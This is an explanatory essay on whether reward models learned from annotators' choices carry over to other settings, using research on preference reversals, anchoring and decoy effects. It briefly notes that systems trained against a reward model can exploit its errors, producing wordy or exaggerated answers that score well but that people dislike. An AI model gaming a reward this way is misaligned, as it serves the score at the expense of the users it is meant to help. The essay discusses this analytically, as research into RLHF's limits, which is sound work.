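# Do learned human preferences carry over when people construct them in context?

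## What a reward model assumes about the people who train it

A reward model is trained on human judgements to give an AI system's output a score that represents how much people prefer it. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and to choose between a chatbot's possible answers. The judgements come from annotators, people who judge AI outputs for training or evaluation. Annotators usually work in one narrow setting, such as a web page with two answers side by side, but the scores shape what millions of people read in quite different settings. Psychologists have argued for decades that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so their answer depends partly on how they are asked. If they are right, a score learned in one setting may not hold in another.

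### From judgements to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. First, developers take a language model trained to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. Next, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and developers train a reward model to predict those picks. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

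One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between AI systems and 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions change. The participant preferred the longer answer, and that choice became one row of training data.

To build the reward model, engineers typically take a language model, remove its final layer and attach a new one that puts out a single number. They then adjust the model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into the probability that one option is chosen over the other:

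$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If annotators choose A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, and the score difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the differences add up to about 2.2, and the formula gives A a 90% chance of beating C, even if nobody compared those two.

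In reinforcement learning, developers use the finished scores to train the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original version. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the model unchanged, generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula, as Liu and colleagues point out.

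In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert shows several interfaces for collecting preferences: an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a pairwise vote with a button for ties, a thumbs up or down, and a grid of images from which the user picks one. Lambert says that almost everyone ends up training on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", whichever interface the annotator used.

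### Where human preferences still enter

Much of today's training does not use human preferences. A program can check a mathematical answer or run the tests on a piece of code, and the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make a task checkable whenever they can. A program returns the same score every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the system in training can learn to exploit. For tasks without a single correct answer, some developers now write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats these as a third kind of reward beside human feedback and checkable answers. Other developers have an AI evaluator make the pairwise choices, guided by written principles. Somebody still has to find out how closely the AI's choices match human ones, and Liu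 and colleagues report that many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

Human preference data is now used mostly for helpfulness, tone, style and taste. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two leading chatbots, where there is no answer key for which is better. Most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), though they disclose little about how they do it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus, and Anthropic says the training mix for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data from user feedback. Firms also buy human comparisons to evaluate models. Arena, which grew out of a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, reached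 annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to firms.

### What the formula takes for granted

The most basic assumption is that each annotator already holds a preference about the answers and that the annotation task captures it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe this assumption in *Position*, which argues that RLHF may not capture genuine preferences. Under this assumption, a choice is a noisy measurement of a value that existed before the question.

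A further assumption is procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, explains it with a comparison to weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on the two sides of a pan balance, or weigh each one separately on a sliding scale. The order comes out the same. Choosing between two options resembles the pan balance, and putting a price or a rating on each resembles the sliding scale, but with preferences the two methods often disagree. (Psychologists call it a preference reversal when one way of asking puts A above B and an equivalent way puts B above A.)

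A reward model gives each answer one score and has no input for how people were asked to judge it. This does no harm as long as the score is only used to predict more choices collected the same way. But a developer relies on procedure invariance, the assumption that preferences stay the same however people are asked, when they treat the score as a measure of how good an answer is for a user who sees it alone, or when they mix ratings, votes and thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback in one training set.

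Another assumption, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that adding a third option does not change the preference between the first two. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a choice model on this axiom in 1959, and the Bradley-Terry model is its two-option case. In Luce's version, the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) calls the assumption very strong but acknowledges that it makes models powerful and interpretable.

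Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show how Luce's model goes wrong for text. Suppose an AI system guesses a person's favourite pet, and half the population prefers dogs and half cats. When the options are "dog" and "cat", half choose each. If "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog", so its share should stay at one half while "cat" and "feline" split the rest. But Luce's model with equal scores gives each word a third, so "dog" loses support to a synonym for "cat". Such near-duplicates are common in text because almost any sentence can be paraphrased.

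Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on questions with four answers each, one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three fuller ones from GPT-4. The model learned to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred the GPT-4 style. To see how this can happen, suppose 70% of annotators prefer fuller answers and pick at random among the three, while the other 30% pick the short one. Each fuller answer is then chosen only about 23% of the time, so the short one appears to be the best of the four. The paper concedes that the problem is not pronounced when annotators compare ordinary pairs. It matters more for interfaces in which people pick one item from many, and for anyone who wants to combine those choices with pairwise comparisons.

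Even when people compare only two answers at a time, a model that gives each answer a single score can't represent some patterns of choice. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different attribute matters most in each comparison. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model.

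### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic opens with a story about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first umpire's view is close to the assumption built into a reward model, that values exist, like body temperature, and people report them with some error. Slovic sides with the third. A constructed preference is one that people put together when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time, rather than one they retrieve from memory.

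On this view, people use a set of methods to construct their preferences instead of consulting a "master list". They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, consider only the most important attribute, cancel out whatever the options have in common, or restructure the problem until one option looks better in every respect. Slovic draws on *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), in which John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson describe people as switching between strategies according to the demands of the task. A person may even change methods halfway through, depending on what information they find. Time pressure, the form of the response and the wording of the options can all change which method a person uses, and therefore the answer they give.

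Query theory is one account of how people construct preferences. It holds that they silently answer a series of questions, and that the earlier questions bring more to mind than the later ones. Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* gives the example of a choice among three CDs. Someone who has to pick one starts by recalling what is good about each, while someone who has to reject one starts with the faults. Recalling either the good points or the faults makes the other temporarily harder to recall, so the order of the questions affects the choice. If the account holds for AI outputs, an annotator asked which poem is better would draw on somewhat different evidence than one asked which is worse.

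Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan first developed the theory to explain why people demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. They asked sellers and buyers to list their thoughts, then scored the order from −1 (every reason against the object came first) to 1 (every reason for it came first). Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers had people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the price gap shrank or disappeared.

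The behavioural science blog Data Colada describes a rival explanation of that gap by Weaver and Frederick, who propose that sellers dislike parting with a thing for less than its market price. Someone who values a mug at $1 will pay at most $1 for it, but will feel cheated selling it for far less than mugs seem to cost. Weaver and Frederick repeatedly found no gap when people's own valuation matched what they believed the market price to be. This weakens the case for query theory as the explanation of buying and selling prices. It does much less to defend procedure invariance, because on this account too a selling price depends on more than how much the seller likes the mug.

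Preferences also need not be wholly constructed. Weber and Johnson themselves say that preferences are neither built from nothing each time nor completely stable, since people draw on memories that persist. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that researchers overstate the constructive view, and that many demonstrations of it result from the experimental method and the difficulty of judging anything in absolute terms. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply to Simonson, finds merit in his criticism and calls for research that combines constructed and inherent preferences. Slovic also limits the claim that preferences are constructed to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

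Much therefore depends on what annotators are judging. The question about South Africa's president has a right answer, and an annotator who knows it will probably give the same verdict in any format. That is less likely with the goldfish poems, which have no right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard picture is reasonable where one answer is clearly better, but expect problems with judgements of harmfulness, emotional support or political neutrality. As checkable rewards take over the tasks with right answers, more of the annotators' remaining work will be judgements where they are most likely to construct their preferences in context.

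A choice rate of 75% can therefore mean several things. Three in four annotators may always prefer A. Each annotator may instead prefer A in three out of four contexts, which Ghafouri and colleagues regard as a weak but real preference that a developer can defensibly train on. Or the annotators may have no view at all, and most choose A because of some incidental feature of the layout. The score difference is 1.1 in all three cases, but only the first gives much reason to expect the same 75% when the question is asked in another form.

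### Three ways for transfer to fail

An elicitation format is the way someone asks for a preference, such as by requesting a price, a 1–7 score, a choice between two options or a click. The elicitation context, *c*, is the format together with the wording, the other options in view and the occasion. A reward model learns P(answer given item, context *c*), and its owners then use it in another context, *c′*. Transfer is how well it predicts the answers people would give in *c′*. For example, a model may learn from paid annotators following a lab's instructions and then be used to predict the preferences of a worried person reading a single reply on a phone. Lambert lists whether workplace labels carry over to end users as an open question. The reward model's formula has no term for *c*, so anything about *c* that affected the judgements but is missing from the training data becomes hidden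 context.

Predictions may fail in *c′* only because of random error. Annotators misclick, get tired, or are nearly indifferent and answer differently from one day to the next. If a person picks A three times in four with no pattern, no model can predict those picks correctly more than 75% of the time, in the old context or the new one. Collecting more judgements averages out the error and gives a better estimate of the underlying rate.

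A real change in what people prefer is a different problem. Someone comparing two poems side by side may favour the more elaborate one, but like the plain one more when given either poem alone. A reward model can then be fully accurate in *c* but wrong in *c′*, and more data from *c* only increases its confidence in predictions that don't hold in *c′*. Asking people questions can also cause such a change. Weber and Johnson cite studies in which a single question about plans to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. Annotators answer many questions, so the process may change their preferences too.

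It is also possible that people's preferences have stayed the same and the model generalizes badly to new items. Training against a reward model makes this likely, because it steers the AI system towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the original data. Liu and colleagues note that this can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that the reward model rates highly and people dislike. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule this out, since those comparisons cover the same range of answers as the original data. The remedy is to collect judgements on new items, which can be done in the same format as before.

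Suppose users complain that a chatbot's replies are too long. Annotators may have really preferred longer answers when they saw two together, or they may have liked a little more detail and the model extrapolated from that. The complaint would be the same in either case, so telling the causes apart requires having the same people, or similar people, judge the same answers both when comparing them and when using the chatbot.

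## Choosing one gamble and putting a higher price on the other

More than fifty years ago, psychologists began asking the same people the same question in two ways, starting with gambles. Gambles are easy to study because a few probabilities and sums of money describe them completely. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs in which one bet was nearly certain to win a little and the other was a long shot at winning more. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Over many plays, the two bets would make almost the same average amount per play, $3.95 for the safe bet and $3.94 for the long shot.

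In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had picked the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, picking the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never showed it.

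### How well the prices predict the choices

Lichtenstein and Slovic published the share of responses for each combination of chosen gamble and higher-priced gamble, so the prices can serve as training data and the choices as a test.

| | Higher price on the safe bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Predicting that people will choose whichever bet they priced higher is right in 54.4% of cases (8.5% + 45.9%). Guessing "safe bet" every time is right in 51%, so knowing a person's own prices for both bets adds about three percentage points. The prices help in the few cases where someone asked more for the safe bet, since 73% of those people had also chosen it. When people asked more for the long shot, only 52% had chosen it.

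The failure looks worse when a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to the order of the prices, with all the safe bets treated as one item and all the long shots as another. The model scores the long shot higher by the natural logarithm of 88.4/11.6, or about 2.0. It therefore predicts that people will choose the long shot 88% of the time, but they chose it 49% of the time.

The experimenters designed the pairs behind these figures to produce reversals, so 54% doesn't estimate how well prices predict choices in general. If one bet paid more than the other at the same odds, prices and choices would surely agree. The result applies to options that are close in overall value but good in different ways.

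Could the students simply have been careless? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this by supposing that a share *p* of responses reflected a true preference for the safe bet in both tasks, with one rate of error for choices and another for prices. Call the four cells of the table *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading along the rows. The two error rates then drop out of the equations, leaving:

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

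For the first experiment, this comes to 0.295. But *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, so no pair of error rates fits the table exactly. The closest fit, at *p* = 0.5, would require the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, but one was nearly fourteen times as common as the other.

The test assumes that errors are as likely to favour one bet as the other, which is doubtful for prices. Someone careless could price the long shot at close to $16, while hardly anyone would ask more than $4 for the safe bet. Sloppy pricing could therefore explain some of the reversals, but it is a poor explanation for the answers of a student whose interview transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic also released. He chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, then priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

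### Real money, a casino and two sceptical economists

That student was one of 14 who took part, one at a time, in a version where the experimenters played the bets on a roulette wheel and paid out the winnings. Each student chose and priced every bet three times, and heard their first two answers before giving the final one. To encourage honest prices, the experimenters spun the wheel for a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that offer, and otherwise played it. An inflated price could not raise the offer and could only lose the student a good sale. Even so, 11 of the 14 reversed at least sometimes, and six did so at every opportunity. Guessing that students would choose the bet they had priced higher was right for 63% of choices, while always guessing the safe bet was right for 57%.

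In another version, people stated the most they would pay to play each bet instead of a selling price, and reversals became less frequent. These buying prices predicted 60% of choices, compared with 53% for the constant guess. Sellers in the first experiment had asked, on average, $3.56 more than the long shots' expected winnings, but buyers did not overbid in this way.

Students might be unusual or new to gambling. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1973) reports a replication in a Las Vegas casino. Customers there also chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, both with bets that lost money on average and with bets that made money.

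These reversals mattered more to economists, because standard theory infers what people value from what they choose and what they will pay. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the reversals persisted even when participants had a financial incentive to answer consistently. After many such experiments, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) wrote in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* that in general about half of participants state prices that contradict their choices.

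### Where the inconsistency comes from

A reversal could arise because people's choices are circular, so that they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Or their choices might be consistent, but the prices they set might not match them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, distinguished between these explanations by adding a sure sum of money to each pair of bets and having people choose between that sum and each bet.

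Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $3.50. She also compares each bet with a sure $5, which lies between her prices. If she would rather have $5 than the long shot, then $6 was too high a price for it. If she would rather have the safe bet than $5, then $3.50 was too low. Both can be true. If neither is true, she prefers the long shot to $5 and $5 to the safe bet, as her prices imply. Her choices then go in a circle, because she also chose the safe bet over the long shot.

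This test covered 18 sets, each with two bets and a sum of money. Circular choices and underpricing the safe bet alone each accounted for less than 10% of the reversals. In the rest, more than 80%, people overpriced the long shot, whether or not they also underpriced the safe bet.

So most of the reversals did not come from the cycles that no single-score model can fit. One set of scores could have fitted most of these choices and another the prices, but no single set could have fitted both.

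### Why people overprice the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for everything else, but not far enough. This would inflate the long shot's price more, because it needs a much larger adjustment from $16 than the safe bet needs from $4. People have no such starting number when they choose between the bets. An experiment with 49 pairs supported the idea that people use different information in the two tasks. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the bigger loss and 34% of the time when the safe bet did, but the size of the losses had no such effect on prices. A bigger prize on the long shot raised its price relative to the safe bet's but had almost no effect on choices.

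Slovic and his later collaborators generalized this into scale compatibility, the hypothesis that a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so dollar prizes count for more when people price a gamble than when they choose between gambles. The idea came from engineering research showing that people respond faster to a light on the left if the correct key is also on the left.

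Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, developed the more general account, in which the weight of each feature depends on how one asks. For a gamble with probability *P* of winning *X* dollars and nothing to lose, the version that Slovic and colleagues describe gives it this value:

$$V = \log P + w \log X$$

The weight *w* on the prize takes one value, α, when people choose and another, β, when they set prices. Someone chooses the safe bet (marked *s*) over the long shot (marked *l*) when

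$$\frac{\log(P_s/P_l)}{\log(X_l/X_s)} > \alpha$$

and prices it higher when the same fraction is larger than β. For a 35/36 chance of $4 against an 11/36 chance of $16, the fraction is about 0.83. A person with α = 0.7 and β = 0.9 will therefore choose the safe bet and ask more for the long shot. In dollars, this person's choices treat the safe bet as worth $3.84 and the long shot as worth $2.94, but their prices are $3.88 and $4.29. The extra weight on the prize has raised the long shot's price by 46% and the safe bet's by 1%, which is the lopsided overpricing that the sure-sum experiment found. When the researchers estimated both weights separately for 179 people, β was larger than α for 87% of them.

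If reversals happen because prizes and prices are both in money, they should be less common when the prizes are something else. Slovic and colleagues had 248 students choose between and price bets for cash, and also bets for prizes such as cinema passes and a weekend on the coast. Reversals fell from 41% of responses with cash to 24% with the other prizes. The students' choices hardly changed, but their prices favoured the safe bet 54% of the time for the other prizes, compared with 33% for cash.

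The effect also occurs when no chance is involved. In another of their experiments, students considered payments such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. In 52% of cases they made the expected reversal, choosing the earlier payment but pricing the later one higher, and in 3% they made the opposite one. The prices therefore agreed with the choices in only about 45% of cases, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

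Another 184 students rated the attractiveness of each delayed payment from 0 to 20. Like people setting prices, they saw the options one at a time, but their ratings mostly agreed with their choices, and only 11% of responses showed the reversal. For these payments, then, the problem came from asking for the answer in dollars, since judging options one at a time was not enough to cause it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine ratings with choices, but it may not hold for scores and rankings of AI answers, which have no prize in dollars and no agreed list of features.

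Compatibility also changes judgements that have a right answer. When 77 students predicted the stock-market value of well-known companies, those who answered in dollars relied mainly on last year's value in dollars, and those who answered with a rank relied mainly on the company's rank by profit. A $75 prize for the best predictions did not prevent this.

Choices are distorted as well as prices. Slovic and colleagues asked 200 students to choose between bets, to price them, and to fill in a missing probability or prize so that two bets became equally attractive. Their answers favoured the safe bet 76% of the time when they chose, 73% when they filled in probabilities, about half the time when they filled in prizes, and 37% when they set prices. If compatibility were the only influence, the figure for choices would fall between those for the two fill-in tasks. Because it was higher than both,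 the researchers also proposed a prominence effect, in which people who are choosing give more weight to the feature they consider most important, here the chance of winning. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, participants likewise favoured the option that was better on the most important feature more often in choices than in money values, with rating scales in between. If annotators do the same, pairwise comparisons will give the feature they consider most important, perhaps accuracy or thoroughness, more weight than it has for them in other settings.

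Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) dispute the contingent weighting account, in which people combine probabilities and prizes by one rule but shift the weights between tasks. They argue that people use a different rule in each task. If only the weights shift, a developer could measure the shift on a few items and correct the rest, but if people switch rules, that correction would fail on items unlike the ones used to measure it.

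### Do people discover what they prefer?

In most of these experiments, participants lost nothing by being inconsistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed some of their students how inconsistency could lose them points. The student with the stable prices, for example, finally valued the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. An experimenter who owns both bets sells him the long shot for 550. He prefers the safe bet, so he agrees to swap the long shot for it. The experimenter then buys the safe bet back for 400, and has both bets again plus 150 of the student's points. The cycle can continue until the student runs out of points or changes his mind.

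Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this scheme, and two refused to change anything. Another student saw that he had used two different methods, but he thought both were "sound enough" and said he wouldn't change them.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) traded against people who reversed, so that reversing lost them money, and the reversals declined. Cox and Grether (1996) found a similar decline when people traded repeatedly in a market. Charles Plott, who had helped run the 1979 experiments, took such results as support for what became known as the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are, and their early, inconsistent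 answers are first attempts.

These results support the hypothesis less strongly than they may seem to. A person losing money to an experimenter can stop the losses by lowering the price of the long shot or by choosing it. Either change would make the answers consistent, but neither has to reflect a preference the person already had. In a repeated market, people may also move their prices towards what others are paying. Better evidence for Plott's hypothesis comes from experiments in which economists removed reversals without any such penalty, by letting people watch the gambles played out before deciding. This suggests that some people priced the long shot badly because they did not realize how rarely it wins.

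Annotators get almost none of this correction. Nobody trades against them if they would have scored two answers the other way round, and they seldom learn whether the advice they preferred worked for anyone. An employer may check their choices against written guidelines or other annotators' choices, but this teaches them to agree with the guidelines or the group. So even if Plott is right, reward models learn from the kind of early answers that he thought people would revise. Researchers could test his view by having annotators run the code or follow the advice, then asking them again both to choose between the answers and to score them. If the choices and scores agree more than before, and still do on new items where nobody has corrected the annotators, that would be evidence that they had an underlying preference to discover.

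## Arbitrary numbers and irrelevant options that shift valuations

People's valuations can be consistent with each other even when they start from an arbitrary number, so consistency alone doesn't show an underlying preference. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so careless answers could cost the students money.

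Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered an average of $16. Bids for the other five products also rose with the digits. Psychologists call it anchoring when a number someone has just considered pulls their answer towards it. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product they liked more, but not how much either was worth to them.

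### Orderly answers around an arbitrary level

People may be unsure what a keyboard costs in the shops, so a second experiment used something with no market price. The 132 participants heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Afterwards everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the same noise, three times each. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents. Both groups asked more for longer noises, in about the same proportions. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, although the participants knew what they were pricing.

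Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If the first offer is $25, their preferences give them little basis for accepting or refusing, but they have to answer, and the answer becomes a precedent. If they accept, they will value a better bottle at more than $25. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness because the later answers are orderly but the level they start from is arbitrary.

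The order of the questions can also set the level. In a third experiment, 90 students priced noises of up to ten minutes, some starting with the shortest and others with the longest. These were their average prices:

| | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Both groups set fairly similar prices for their first noise, then adjusted up or down from there. A model fitted to the first row would predict the price differences between successive durations in the second row to within 15 cents, but it would overestimate every price in that row by about $1.90.

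The first number people consider can influence their valuations more than later ones. When 44 students priced three different noises after considering 10, 50 and 90 cents in turn, or the same amounts in reverse, the first amount had more influence on the third price than the amount they had considered seconds before. The effect of the first number also persisted in auctions where participants saw each other's bids. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups with different anchors stayed far apart. For a minute of noise, the average bid was 67 cents in the low-anchor groups and $2.11 in the high-anchor groups. Agreement among annotators who have trained together could likewise reflect a shared starting point.

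### Why a model can pass its test and still be wrong

A standard accuracy test could miss the problem. Suppose annotators score medical answers from 0 to 100, and each useful fact adds five points. On Monday, the instructions include a sample answer with no useful facts and a score of 30, and the annotators work upwards from there. On Tuesday, similar annotators see the same sample with a score of 60. Answers with one, three and five useful facts get 35, 45 and 55 on Monday, but 65, 75 and 85 on Tuesday.

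A developer trains a reward model on most of Monday's scores and tests it on the rest. The error is close to zero because the training and test answers were scored from the same starting point. But the model's predictions for Tuesday are all 30 points too low. If the chatbot shows only answers that score above 60, it will show none of the three answers with a model trained on Monday's scores and all three with one trained on Tuesday's. A developer who tested on Tuesday's data but checked only the ranking would miss the fault, because the ranking is the same on both days.

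Pooling the two sessions can produce wrong rankings. If Tuesday's annotators had scored only recipes, a model trained on both sessions would learn that a recipe with one useful fact, scored 65, is better than a medical answer with five, scored 55. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets would not expose this error, because both sets would contain the same mismatch.

Pairwise comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a shift that affects every answer's score equally cancels out in the Bradley-Terry model. The noise experiments also give some reason to trust comparisons. Students with high anchors demanded more money to hear the noise, but they ranked it about the same as other students did among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The anchors also did not significantly change how many people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise,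 although with 44 participants that test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Comparisons are still vulnerable to arbitrary numbers when they require a trade-off. In the final experiment, 59 people tasted a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and heard the noise. Half of them then considered whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup of the mixture or hear one minute of the noise, and the other half considered the same choice with three minutes of noise. Everyone then made a long series of choices between drinks of various sizes and noises of various lengths. On average, the one-minute group preferred the noise to the drink up to 82 seconds, and the three-minute group up to 162 seconds. Both groups would put up with more noise to avoid a larger drink, as one would expect.

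Each of these answers was a choice between two options, so a Bradley-Terry model could fit either group well. It would learn that a drink is about as bad as 82 seconds of noise if trained on one group, and 162 seconds if trained on the other. Annotators face similar trade-offs when one answer is more thorough and the other is easier to read. If an early example affects how much extra length they will accept for one more useful detail, a model trained on their pairwise choices will learn that trade-off.

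### How much anchoring survives replication

Later experiments have mostly found weaker effects, and some have found none. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product study with students in a laboratory, using random numbers from a computer instead of social security digits. Among 78 buyers, the 20% with the highest numbers offered an average of $28 for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $31. Anchoring was not significant for any of the six products. When 79 other students named selling prices, it was significant for one of the six products. It was not significant for any of six lotteries.

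Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the first noise experiment with 116 people. The high-anchor group asked for 29% more than the low-anchor group, compared with 50% in the original, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, dispute that anchoring is fragile. They varied the source of the number, the setting and the participants, and still found that anchors substantially changed what people would pay. None of these variations explained why earlier studies had disagreed. Anchors had more influence when they fell within the range people might plausibly pay.

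Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the valuation. The anchor therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in valuations (the square of the correlation). In the original product study, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, or 10% to 27% of the variation. The pooled correlation was 0.21 for anchors Li and colleagues classed as explicitly random, and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the item, such as a price another person had supposedly paid.

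Even the figure for random anchors may be too high, because some participants may not have believed the numbers were random. In an earlier experiment that used social security digits, about a third of participants said they thought the number was informative. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) removed this doubt by having 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price for a bottle of wine. People with above-median rolls then asked for €6.07 on average and the rest for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

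The same authors reviewed experiments with real payments and found no anchoring where the number was transparently uninformative. That category contained only one experiment of their own and those by Fudenberg and colleagues, so the null result comes from only two research teams. They classed the random numbers used by Yoon and colleagues as questionable because the instructions did not rule out a link with the true price. This objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any positive result could come from participants who suspected a link.

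A much larger review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results from judgements of all kinds, including factual estimates. High and low anchors moved answers apart by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, but the effect was smaller or absent when the numbers were random or people had incentives to answer well. The reviews agree fairly well that obviously random numbers have little effect on valuations and that numbers that could be informative have a larger one.

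Most numbers that annotators see suggest what a normal rating is, such as a sample score in the guidelines, the default position of a slider or another annotator's rating. It is reasonable for annotators to use this information. An annotator who learns from the guidelines that an ordinary answer deserves 60 has learned how to use the scale. But if the training data leave out the guidelines, the model treats this convention as part of how much people like the answers. These experiments involved products, noises and lotteries, so they don't show how many points a sample score would add to judgements of AI answers.

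### Decoys and their limits

An extra option can shift choices without any misleading number. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this decoy effect in 1982. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, illustrate it with three applicants for a nursing job:

| Applicant | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
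| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |

Applicant C has more experience of patient care than B but is worse than A on both counts, so hardly anyone should hire C. Yet people who see all three applicants tend to pick A more often than people who see only A and B. One plausible reason is that A is clearly better than C, which makes choosing A easier to justify, but researchers have not settled on an explanation.

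A model that gives each option a fixed score can't produce this pattern. Under Luce's rule, adding C adds a positive term to the denominator of A's probability, so A's share has to fall. The decoy effect therefore conflicts with an even weaker assumption than independence of irrelevant alternatives, namely that a new option never makes an existing one more popular. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, let each option's score depend on what else is available. If the presence of C adds a boost *d* to A's score, the probability becomes

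$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A+d}}{e^{r_A+d}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

If A and B both start with a score of zero, A is chosen more than half the time whenever $e^d$ is greater than $1 + e^{r_C}$. A decoy that almost nobody chooses has a very low $r_C$, so even a small boost $d$ is enough.

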